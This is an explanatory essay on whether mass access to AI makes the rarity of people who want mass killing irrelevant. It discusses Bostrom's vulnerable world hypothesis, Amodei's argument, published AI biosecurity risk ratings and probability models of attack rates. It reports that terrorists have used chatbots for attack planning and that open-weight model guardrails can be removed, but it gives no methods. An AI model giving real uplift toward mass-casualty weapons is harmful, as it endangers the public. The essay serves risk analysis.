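# How rare is the wish to kill everyone, and does mass access to AI make that rarity irrelevant?

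## The claim and the terms it uses

Omnicide is the killing of every human being. Very few people want it, and few even want to kill strangers by the thousand. Researchers who study catastrophic risk disagree about how much that rarity will continue to protect people. Some argue that AI systems will offer expert help to anyone who asks, giving so many people access to the means of mass killing that at least one of those people will want to use them. Others doubt that a chatbot's help changes much, or worry more about people who already have training and a laboratory.

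The argument combines a claim about motive with a claim about means. The first is that people who want mass death are very rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy", and that the few who do seldom have the biological expertise and resources for a serious attack. The second claim is that this rarity protects the world only while few people could act on such a wish. Suppose that one person in ten million would attempt a mass killing in a given year if able to, and that a thousand people have the ability. The world can then expect one attempt in ten thousand years. If ten million people have the ability, it can expect one a year, even though the share of people who would make the attempt is the same.

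Those figures are invented. Hardly anyone disputes the multiplication, but people disagree about whether it fits real people, weapons and AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point about means with a thought experiment in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has restated it for AI. Amodei fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people and that, if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

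### Terms

Omnicidal intent is the wish to kill every human being. Mass-casualty intent is the wish to kill a large number of people, with or without a limit. A terrorist who wants to empty an enemy's cities so that his own people can move in has mass-casualty intent but not omnicidal intent. A self-spreading weapon, such as a contagious pathogen, is one whose harm grows after release without further action by the attacker. This terrorist has a reason to avoid such a weapon, but someone who used one hoping to kill a few hundred people might kill millions.

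The per-person rate is the chance that a randomly chosen person makes a serious attempt at mass killing in a given year. Fantasies and threats do not count. The capable population is the group of people who could carry out a particular attack if they tried. It needs a separate estimate for each kind of attack, because far more people can fire a gun into a crowd than can grow a virus.

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a task. It depends on the person and on what they would have used instead, such as a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. That definition suits investigators who look back at an operation, while the first suits experimenters, who can give an AI system to some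 volunteers and withhold it from others.

A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without a group's direction. Lone actors matter to the argument because they have no colleagues to supply the skills they lack. Africanews' *Global terrorism deaths surge by 11% in 2024* (2025), which draws on the Global Terrorism Index, reports that they carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the previous five years. An insider, who may also be a lone actor, has a job that gives trusted access to dangerous materials, machines or knowledge. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. The article's example is a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI help, who has a better chance of building a biological weapon than an untrained person who means harm.

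### Users, capable people and attackers

People in this debate mix up three numbers: how many people use AI, how many people AI could make capable of a mass-casualty attack, and how many people would try one.

The number of users is the easiest to find. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced on July 31, 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, according to *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI's own *The work now within reach* gives the figure as more than a billion a week. Multiplying a billion by the invented rate of one in ten million gives a hundred attempts at mass killing every year, but this assumes that every user, however casual, could build a weapon.

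The number of people AI could make capable is much harder to estimate. It depends on the model, what the model refuses to do, and whether people have what a conversation cannot supply, such as materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work unnoticed. It also depends on what was stopping people before. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been too few attacks to show whether lack of knowledge is the real barrier to biological weapons. If it isn't, giving a billion people an excellent biology tutor would hardly increase the number who are capable.

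The people who would try are a fraction of those who are capable, and that fraction may differ from the one for the general public. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Batalis takes this as a sign that having the skill does not make people want to use it. That is a reasonable inference, although many of those graduates could not make a weapon either. But a doctorate takes years of work among supervisors and colleagues, which may well screen out people who would attack. AI might provide some of the skill without the screening. Amodei relies on this point when he argues, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, that most individual bad actors are disturbed people and that the unskilled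 among them might gain the most from AI. If so, a rate taken from trained biologists is too low for the people whom AI would add. Assuming a higher rate could also be a mistake, because a person too disturbed to finish a long project may remain incapable however good the advice is.

### Access and risk ratings in late 2026

AI developers publish their own judgments of how much a new model could help someone do serious harm. In September 2026 Anthropic rated its model Claude Mythos 5.1 "CB-1" (the letters stand for chemical and biological). A model at that level could give real help to a person with only basic technical training who was trying to make a weapon of a known kind. Anthropic held, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside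 critique, urged the company to build new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

The CB-1 rating describes the sort of person the model could help, which comes close to describing the capable population. It does not include a count of these people or an estimate of how many would complete the rest of an attack.

OpenAI has a similar level for biology, "High", for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It applied that level's safeguards to *ChatGPT agent* in 2025 as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. Its latest cybersecurity ratings are higher. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, given suitable tools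 and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The biological ratings bear more directly on mass killing, because a break-in to a computer network kills people only if something they depend on then fails.

A rating describes what a model can do, which is often more than the public can get out of it. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also changes the safeguards over time. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology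 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had cut those blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

None of this binds someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded and run outside the developer's control. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can remove the guardrails from such models. These figures cover general ability and hacking, and the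 gap in biology may be different. If it is similar, safeguards at the leading companies give the world about half a year before the same ability is free to download.

### What "decisive" could mean

People who say that AI access is decisive, or that it makes the rarity of murderous intent irrelevant, may mean any of three things.

People who say that mass access to AI makes this rarity irrelevant may mean that one attack becomes likely within some period. That claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the period and the size of the attack. A 3.5% chance each year adds up to about even odds over twenty years, so the same estimate may reassure someone who sees the yearly figure and alarm someone who sees the twenty-year figure.

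They may mean that intent stops limiting the risk. This makes sense when many successful attacks are expected, although taken literally it sounds backwards, since the wish to attack would be the only limit left if everybody had the means. If the world can expect one successful attack in a thousand years, halving the number of would-be killers halves the danger. If it can expect ten a year, halving them leaves five, which is no better for a civilization that a single success would ruin. So rarity becomes irrelevant only once the expected number is well above one. Below that, every would-be attacker whom the police catch or a doctor treats still makes a difference.

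Or they may mean that AI access outweighs every other influence on the risk, which would require evidence about those other influences too. Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of the work needed on biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that money would be best spent on basic gaps in biosecurity, such as the fact that the US doesn't require firms selling made-to-order DNA to screen their orders. States are another influence. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Someone could expect a catastrophic attack within twenty years and still think that weak screening or a government laboratory contributes more to the danger than chatbots.

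### Why the evidence is indirect

The best evidence for the claim would be an attack in which AI help made mass killing possible. Nobody has publicly documented one, if "mass" means at least hundreds of deaths, but people already use AI to plan violence. Adam Hadley, the founder of the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* gave the same totals in November 2026. In one case, the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi, Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT for research beforehand, according to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

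The 70 deaths average a little more than two per case, and this is a familiar kind of killing. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Jülich about its enthusiasm for AI. Likewise, Jülich called the group's use of AI conventional, though some of the former members said it had once considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Records like these show that some violent people turn to AI, but not how many of the deaths would have happened anyway, or whether the same help would enable anyone to carry out a far larger attack.

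There have been few biological attacks of any sort to learn from. Batalis puts the number at fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. Intent is hard to observe even while someone is using an AI model. After Anthropic published five cases of suspected biological misuse in September 2026, its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that users do not announce a plan to kill everybody (Engadget, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*). Vaccine research can look much like weapons research. In an earlier safety document quoted by Transformer, Anthropic also attributed its "limited understanding of the threat actors" partly to restrictions on information.

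Every estimate therefore relies on proxies. Researchers use counts of past attackers to estimate the per-person rate, and trials in which volunteers work with or without AI to estimate uplift. They can study guns and poisons to see what happens when a lethal method becomes easier to get. Each proxy is imperfect. For example, the volunteers in a trial are not trying to kill anyone, and counts of past attackers leave out people who wanted to kill a million people but never found a way to begin.

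## The easy-nukes thought experiment and its restatement for AI

The best-known version of the argument imagines a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the difficulty of making either is part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, a design that matches no real device.

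The Szilard of the story sees the danger and tries to keep the secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If he wins over President Roosevelt and the government bans nuclear physics, universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists speculate about the reason until some of them guess it. Scientists in other countries discover it independently. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments have the political support to confiscate glass and batteries, but there is too much glass to collect. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists, people avenging old defeats and people who simply want to "see what would happen" to destroy many more cities. In what he calls the optimistic ending, states survive by spying on everyone and punishing possession of the banned materials with measures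 such as execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has broken down so far that nobody can build more of them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

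That condition is the present state of the world, and it has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly objects to the act. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, while a few, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

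Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is now more than 1.2 billion people and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic countermeasures, and he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

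Bostrom calls the danger in the Szilard story a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His other types come from powerful states with a reason to strike first, from millions of ordinary people who each do a little damage, and from accidents. He uses the case of powerful states to show when rarity does protect people. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming, whereas the same rate among everyone on Earth would amount to about 8,000 people.

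Bostrom does not number his premises, but the argument for a Type-1 vulnerability comes to this:

1. Some technology will let individuals or small groups kill on a mass scale.
2. In any large population, a few people would choose to do so, whatever it cost them.
3. Some of the people who would do it will also be able to.
4. The police will not stop nearly all of them in time, and the threat of punishment will not deter them.
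5. Defenses will not keep the total harm below the level of devastation.
6. Therefore the devastation of civilization is extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

He calls the hypothesis that such a technology exists "an open question", although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He is more confident about what would follow if it did exist. Mind Matters (2021) quotes an essay in which he and Matthew van der Merwe call it "virtually certain" that any sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction would lead to the devastation of civilization.

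### How easy is too easy

A technology can be harder to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability if each use does more damage. Bostrom illustrates this with three scenarios. In "very easy nukes", anybody can build a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilization is plainly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. "Moderately easy bio-doom" requires the same people and time, but produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years in this scenario, because one successful group is enough to destroy it.

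Bringing down civilization with bombs would take hundreds of attackers, although they wouldn't need to coordinate or know of one another. Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion, mental illness and curiosity as possible motives. Few people with these motives want everyone dead. An extortionist wants money, and a man avenging an injustice may want to destroy one particular capital. So "easy nukes" could bring down civilization even if nobody wanted to kill everyone, and evidence that this wish is rare would be little comfort.

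An extortionist might threaten to release a plague, but he would have little reason to do so, since it could kill him and whoever was going to pay. The more a weapon destroys, the fewer people are likely to want to use it, which partly offsets the trade-off between ease and destructiveness. Bostrom concedes something similar in a note on malicious hackers, who already show many of the motives on his list, including extortion and curiosity. He thinks far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to break into a computer.

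### Amodei's version

In the Szilard story, the weapon itself is simple. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), considers weapons that remain difficult to make, and worries that AI will supply the skill. He begins with the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning, published 25 years earlier, that new technologies would empower "extreme individuals". Amodei suggests that the motive for mass killing and the ability to carry it out may be negatively correlated. A disturbed loner may want to kill huge numbers of strangers but be unable to do it. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such a person seldom wants to kill on that scale.

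Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the skill of a trained virologist. He pictures a model going beyond reciting facts to guide an average person through a complex process for weeks or months, helping whenever something goes wrong, as a technician helps a customer fix a computer.

If Amodei is right that more able people are less likely to want mass death, counting the newly capable people understates the increase in danger. Suppose that virologists are ten times less likely than other people to want mass death. Giving their skill to a thousand times as many people from the general public would raise the expected number of willing and able attackers about ten thousandfold. But Amodei says only that the correlation between ability and this wish "may" be negative, and past attackers are a poor test of it. He answers the objection that many terrorists are fairly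 well educated by pointing out that only very able people succeed at attacks that demand great ability, whatever is true of everyone who would like to try. This answer is sound, but it also means that records of successful attackers can't confirm his view.

The loner also needs materials and equipment, which in Bostrom's story are household objects. Amodei holds that advances in molecular biology have already made materials much easier to get, which leaves expertise as the main barrier. Steph Batalis doubts whether lack of knowledge is what stops people, and that doubt therefore matters more to Amodei's version than to Bostrom's.

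Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone else raise, is that bad actors might not use models for biological attacks even if the models could help. Such an attack could easily infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at anyone in particular. It might also take months of work, which may require more patience than most disturbed people have. In a note, he adds that styles of mass murder come and go like fads. Serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, without any new technology to explain the change. By that account, killers can leave an available method unused for a long time.

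Amodei nonetheless considers this "very flimsy protection". A fad can turn toward biology as easily as away from it. Ideological terrorists may have the patience that loners lack, as the 9/11 hijackers did. Future weapons that target people of a particular ancestry might attract killers who would reject an indiscriminate plague. Even an extremely rare motive, he writes, "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack as soon as many people become able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

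The phrase about materializing once leaves out several conditions. The motive has to appear in someone who also has the patience, materials and luck to finish, and who chooses a weapon with which one success is enough. Amodei's reply shows that impatience and distaste can't guarantee safety, but they might still reduce the danger a great deal if the number of capable people is not too large.

### Does every act have some takers?

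Bostrom writes that his conclusion about "easy nukes" almost follows from the law of large numbers. Under that law, if each person independently has the same chance of doing something, the share of a large population who do it will be close to that chance. The law doesn't establish that the chance is above zero, or above one in ten billion, so Bostrom separately assumes that any randomly chosen person has a "small but appreciable" chance of being motivated to cause this kind of destruction. He later calls it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, but offers no count or survey in support.

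If the true share were one in a billion, the residual would contain about eight people. Working separately, they would be unlikely to destroy hundreds of cities, but one of them could release a plague. It is hard to dispute that some people would destroy a single city if they could, since people already kill as many strangers as they can with guns and bombs. There is less evidence that anyone able to kill billions would knowingly do it.

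The share may also change over time. Bostrom expects imitators once a first attack has shown everyone what is possible. Amodei's note on fads supports this expectation, because he attributes the fads to killers copying one another.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen answers the objection that nobody really wants the world to end. He writes that there is a long history of people trying to end it, some expecting to die and others expecting to be among the few saved. His main example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Many who tried were seriously mentally ill and not very competent, and Nielsen worries that superhuman AI would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

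Nielsen gives a different answer to people who grant that a few such actors exist and propose to monitor them. He replies that many people want to dominate others, and that competition between them could push dangerous technology forward even if nobody wanted a catastrophe. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the nuclear arms race, in which states maintain world-ending arsenals to deter one another. This is a good reason to worry about powerful weapons but a weaker reason to worry about mass access to AI, because the actors in this example are governments with ordinary motives, which could build such weapons without a chatbot's help.

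### Are the willing becoming more able?

If technology has been putting mass killing within reach of more and more people, individuals and small groups should be doing more damage than before. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that this had happened. He said many people in the tech world warned that small groups could do ever more harm with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking, but he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

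Hanson also cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

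This counts against the idea that the world has been drifting steadily toward "easy nukes". It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose black ball is a sudden discovery that need not follow any trend. Amodei's position is in between. Cheap printing, mass education and the internet all spread technical knowledge, and if none of them visibly raised the number of people one person could kill, Amodei has to explain why AI would be different. Sandberg's point about support teams suggests an explanation. AI could replace some of the colleagues a lone actor lacks, at least those who give advice, though it would be less able to replace those who do the physical work. Hanson's post also dates from 2018, before the public had chatbots that could give expert help, so it can't show what they have changed.

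### Can defense keep pace?

In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when a later technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. Amodei doubts this will happen soon in biology, because a disease spreads on its own while the response requires people to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep up with attackers by investing in defense.

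Nielsen thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose. On this argument, they could do so again by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using AI to help police and intelligence agencies. He grants that for every technology people were slow to control, such as asbestos or leaded gasoline, there are thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. But he worries about speed, because institutions need time to adapt and a new technology can surprise even experts. He also sees no guarantee that a simple weapon will have a simple defense.

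Nielsen's favorite comparison is to fire. He notes that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. The money goes to measures such as safer materials, building codes and detection, and hardly anyone tries to make matches that can't burn down a house. He wants AI companies to learn from this example that guardrails on a model are no substitute for making the world outside it safer.

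Fire is also a partial counterexample to the argument about rare killers. Nearly every adult can start a fire, and some people want to burn down buildings with others inside, yet cities still stand. Protecting them took enormous spending and centuries of practice on fires that most people survived. A contagious pathogen that killed a large part of humanity on its first release would not allow for such practice.

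The same weapon can be devastating in one society and bearable in another. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) observes that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on, among other things, the immune systems exposed to it. He also names a "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the opposite of Bostrom's. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies people might ever invent. By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, a question whose answer changes as technologies and institutions change.

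### Ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Make preventive policing extremely effective.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He thinks halting technology in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Governments and scientists could still hold back the most dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones, such as monitoring disease outbreaks.

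Bostrom thinks changing motives would achieve little against a Type-1 vulnerability. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many willing people a new technology would require. He assumes that this number is spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, then, that it is equally likely to be between one and ten, between ten and a hundred, or between a hundred and a thousand, and that the residual contains a thousand people. Civilization falls in every case. Halving the residual to 500 saves it only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has about a 10% chance. His estimate applies to a technology with which an average person could kill at least a million people. He agrees that screening job applicants more closely could make a meaningful difference as long as only specialists in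 a certain kind of laboratory can use a technology.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would also be necessary, because a pandemic could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its residents. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could entrench a dictatorship, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

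Hanson was unhappy with how little Bostrom's paper said about the dangers of strong governance. Bostrom had passed over them as already well known, but Hanson thought that anyone looking for new advantages of strong governance should also look for new disadvantages. He cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. Nielsen hopes for surveillance designed to protect liberty, for example through encryption that lets a company screen a DNA order without reading it, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system this way.

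In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that membership in the apocalyptic residual is not fixed, and that researchers should ask what turns someone into a member. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He proposes to shrink the residual by deradicalizing people and limiting the spread of totalitarian movements. He thinks this would at least delay devastation, and would help more if devastation required some minimum number of attackers.

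Ćirković supports the effect with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology. He doesn't examine a sample of real attackers, so the size of the fraction is unknown. His warning about surveillance is still plausible, because a state that watches everyone to catch the residual may lead some people to hate society enough to join the residual.

He would also like researchers to map possible technologies in advance, as strategy games do with their "tech trees", so that people could identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom mentions that assessing a risk can increase it by producing information that helps an attacker. A good map of the most dangerous technologies would also help the apocalyptic residual.

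## Multiplying a tiny rate by millions of people

Bostrom and Amodei both rely on the idea that an extremely rare wish will turn up somewhere in a large enough population. The same simple mathematics describes lottery wins and house fires. It gives precise answers only when the size of the capable population and the per-person rate are known, and nobody has directly measured either for an attack that could kill millions.

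### The chance of at least one attempt

If N people are capable of making an attempt and the yearly rate per person is p, the expected number of attempts per year is Np. This is an average, so it can be a fraction. An Np of 0.1 means about one attempt every ten years.

Finding the chance of at least one attempt takes another step. Each person has a chance of 1 − p of making no attempt that year. If people act independently, the chance that all N of them make none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is whatever remains:

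1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The shorter formula depends only on the product Np, so a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking are about as likely to produce at least one attack as a billion people who each have a one-in-a-billion chance.

The table below sets p at one in a billion and changes only the number of capable people.

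| Capable people (N) | Expected attempts per year (Np) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 86% |
| 500 million | 0.5 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2 billion | 2 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 5 billion | 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

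As long as the expected number of attempts per year stays well below one, ten times as many capable people means almost ten times the chance of an attempt. Above one, the chance is already high, so adding people raises it much less. With a billion capable people and a yearly rate of one in a billion, about 37% of years would have no attempt, another 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more.

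The size of Np determines how much prevention has to achieve. To hold the yearly chance of an attempt to 1%, the expected number has to be about 0.01, so a world that starts at ten attempts a year needs a thousandfold cut. The risk doesn't jump when Np reaches one, and the figure depends on the unit of time, since one attempt a year is a twelfth of an attempt a month.

Amodei, in a passage that Axios quotes, describes the behavior of disturbed attackers as "unpredictable and irrational". The formula allows for this because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a particular person will do. An insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because thousands burn every year. There is no comparable record from which to estimate how many people will try to kill millions.

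### Filters between a wish and an attack

Suppose that a billion people use AI and that one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, would begin planning a mass killing in a given year. Most plans fail or are abandoned. To succeed, a planner has to choose a method that could kill a very large number of people, keep working until the attack is ready, and avoid arrest. If a tenth of the people who reach each step get past it, 100 remain after the first step, ten after the second, and one after the third.

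With one completed attack expected per year, the chance of at least one is again 63%. But the result is very sensitive to the filters. If each filter lets through a third of people, we should expect 37 completed attacks a year, and if each lets through a hundredth, one in a thousand years. Both fractions may sound like reasonable guesses about how many angry people persist with a long project, so models like this can give almost any answer. Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn and the political scientist John Mueller reached contrasting conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models.

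The filters also limit how much AI can increase the number of attacks. Removing a filter that lets through a tenth of people multiplies the number of attacks by ten at most. If AI helped people finish their plans but didn't affect their choice of method or policing, one attack a year could become no more than ten. A larger increase would require AI to weaken several filters, weaken one that stops nearly everybody, or make more people want to attack. Amodei in effect argues that biological skill is a filter that stops nearly everybody.

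Multiplying the fractions works only if each one is measured among the people who passed the earlier filters. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 planners are patient, careful and ambitious, and pass all three filters, while the other 900 fail all three. Each filter lets through a tenth of the planners, so multiplying the fractions gives one person who completes an attack, when the actual number is 100. The estimate can also be too high. If the people who persist mostly chose an easy method, such as a gun, hardly anyone will complete the worst kind of attack.

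The relation between motive and ability poses the same difficulty. Suppose that in a population of 100 million, a million people are capable of some attack and 100 are willing to carry it out. If willingness is unrelated to capability, the expected number of people who are both is one. If willing people are only a tenth as likely as others to be capable, as Amodei's suggestion of a negative correlation might imply, the expected number is 0.1.

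Now suppose that AI makes everybody capable. All 100 willing people can then act, whatever the correlation was before. The danger grows a hundredfold if willingness and capability were unrelated, and a thousandfold if willing people were a tenth as likely to be capable. The second increase is larger because the negative correlation had made the world safer than the simple product suggests, but the final danger is the same in both cases.

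It is also unclear whether willing people are more or less capable than average. In the model Righetti uses, people with doctorates in laboratory biology are about ten times as likely to try to make a virus in a given year as people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. That figure is an assumption too, and it concerns only one method, which specialists might choose because they know it. If willing people are already more capable than average, fewer of them lack the skills that AI could provide.

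### How long a civilization could last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), by the physician John Sotos, also uses the formula to estimate how long a detectable civilization survives on average. That average is one of the quantities multiplied together in the Drake equation to estimate how many detectable civilizations there are in the galaxy.

The model has two parameters. E is the number of people able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilization is still standing after y years is

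C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The exponent Ey is a number of person-years. Ten thousand people who stay capable for ten years contribute 100,000 person-years. Setting C(y) to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(EP) years, where 0.7 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2.

In one case Sotos considers, there are 10,000 capable people and P is one in ten million. The median survival time is about 700 years, but the chance of collapse reaches 1% in about ten years.

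To get a realistic value for E, Sotos counted about 180,000 authors in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, who had five or more papers on genetic techniques. He concluded that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology.

Counting papers can't measure P, however, and Sotos assumed its values. Median survival depends on P as much as on E. With 180,000 capable people, it is about 39 years if P is one in ten million, 390 years if P is one in a hundred million, and 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these rates. The number of authors is also only a rough measure of how many people are capable, since someone can publish five papers on genetic techniques without being able to design a pathogen that would end civilization. If only one author in a hundred could do so, each survival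 time would be a hundred times longer.

The model also assumes that the first person to try always succeeds. In practice, a weapon may fail, an outbreak may die out, or a civilization may suffer terribly and recover. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, median survival would again be a hundred times longer. Governments would probably also respond to failed attempts with better defenses and closer policing, which the model leaves out because it ends with the first attempt.

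Sotos's formula also assumes that E, the number of capable people, stays constant, which makes the model too optimistic for a period when AI is spreading. Suppose instead that the capable population starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, while P stays at one in ten million. Over ten years, that adds up to about 10.2 million person-years instead of 100,000, and the chance of collapse rises from 1% to 64%. Doctoral programs could not double the number of virologists every year, but a company can give a new model to millions of people in a day. How much the capable population would grow with the number of users depends on the filters.

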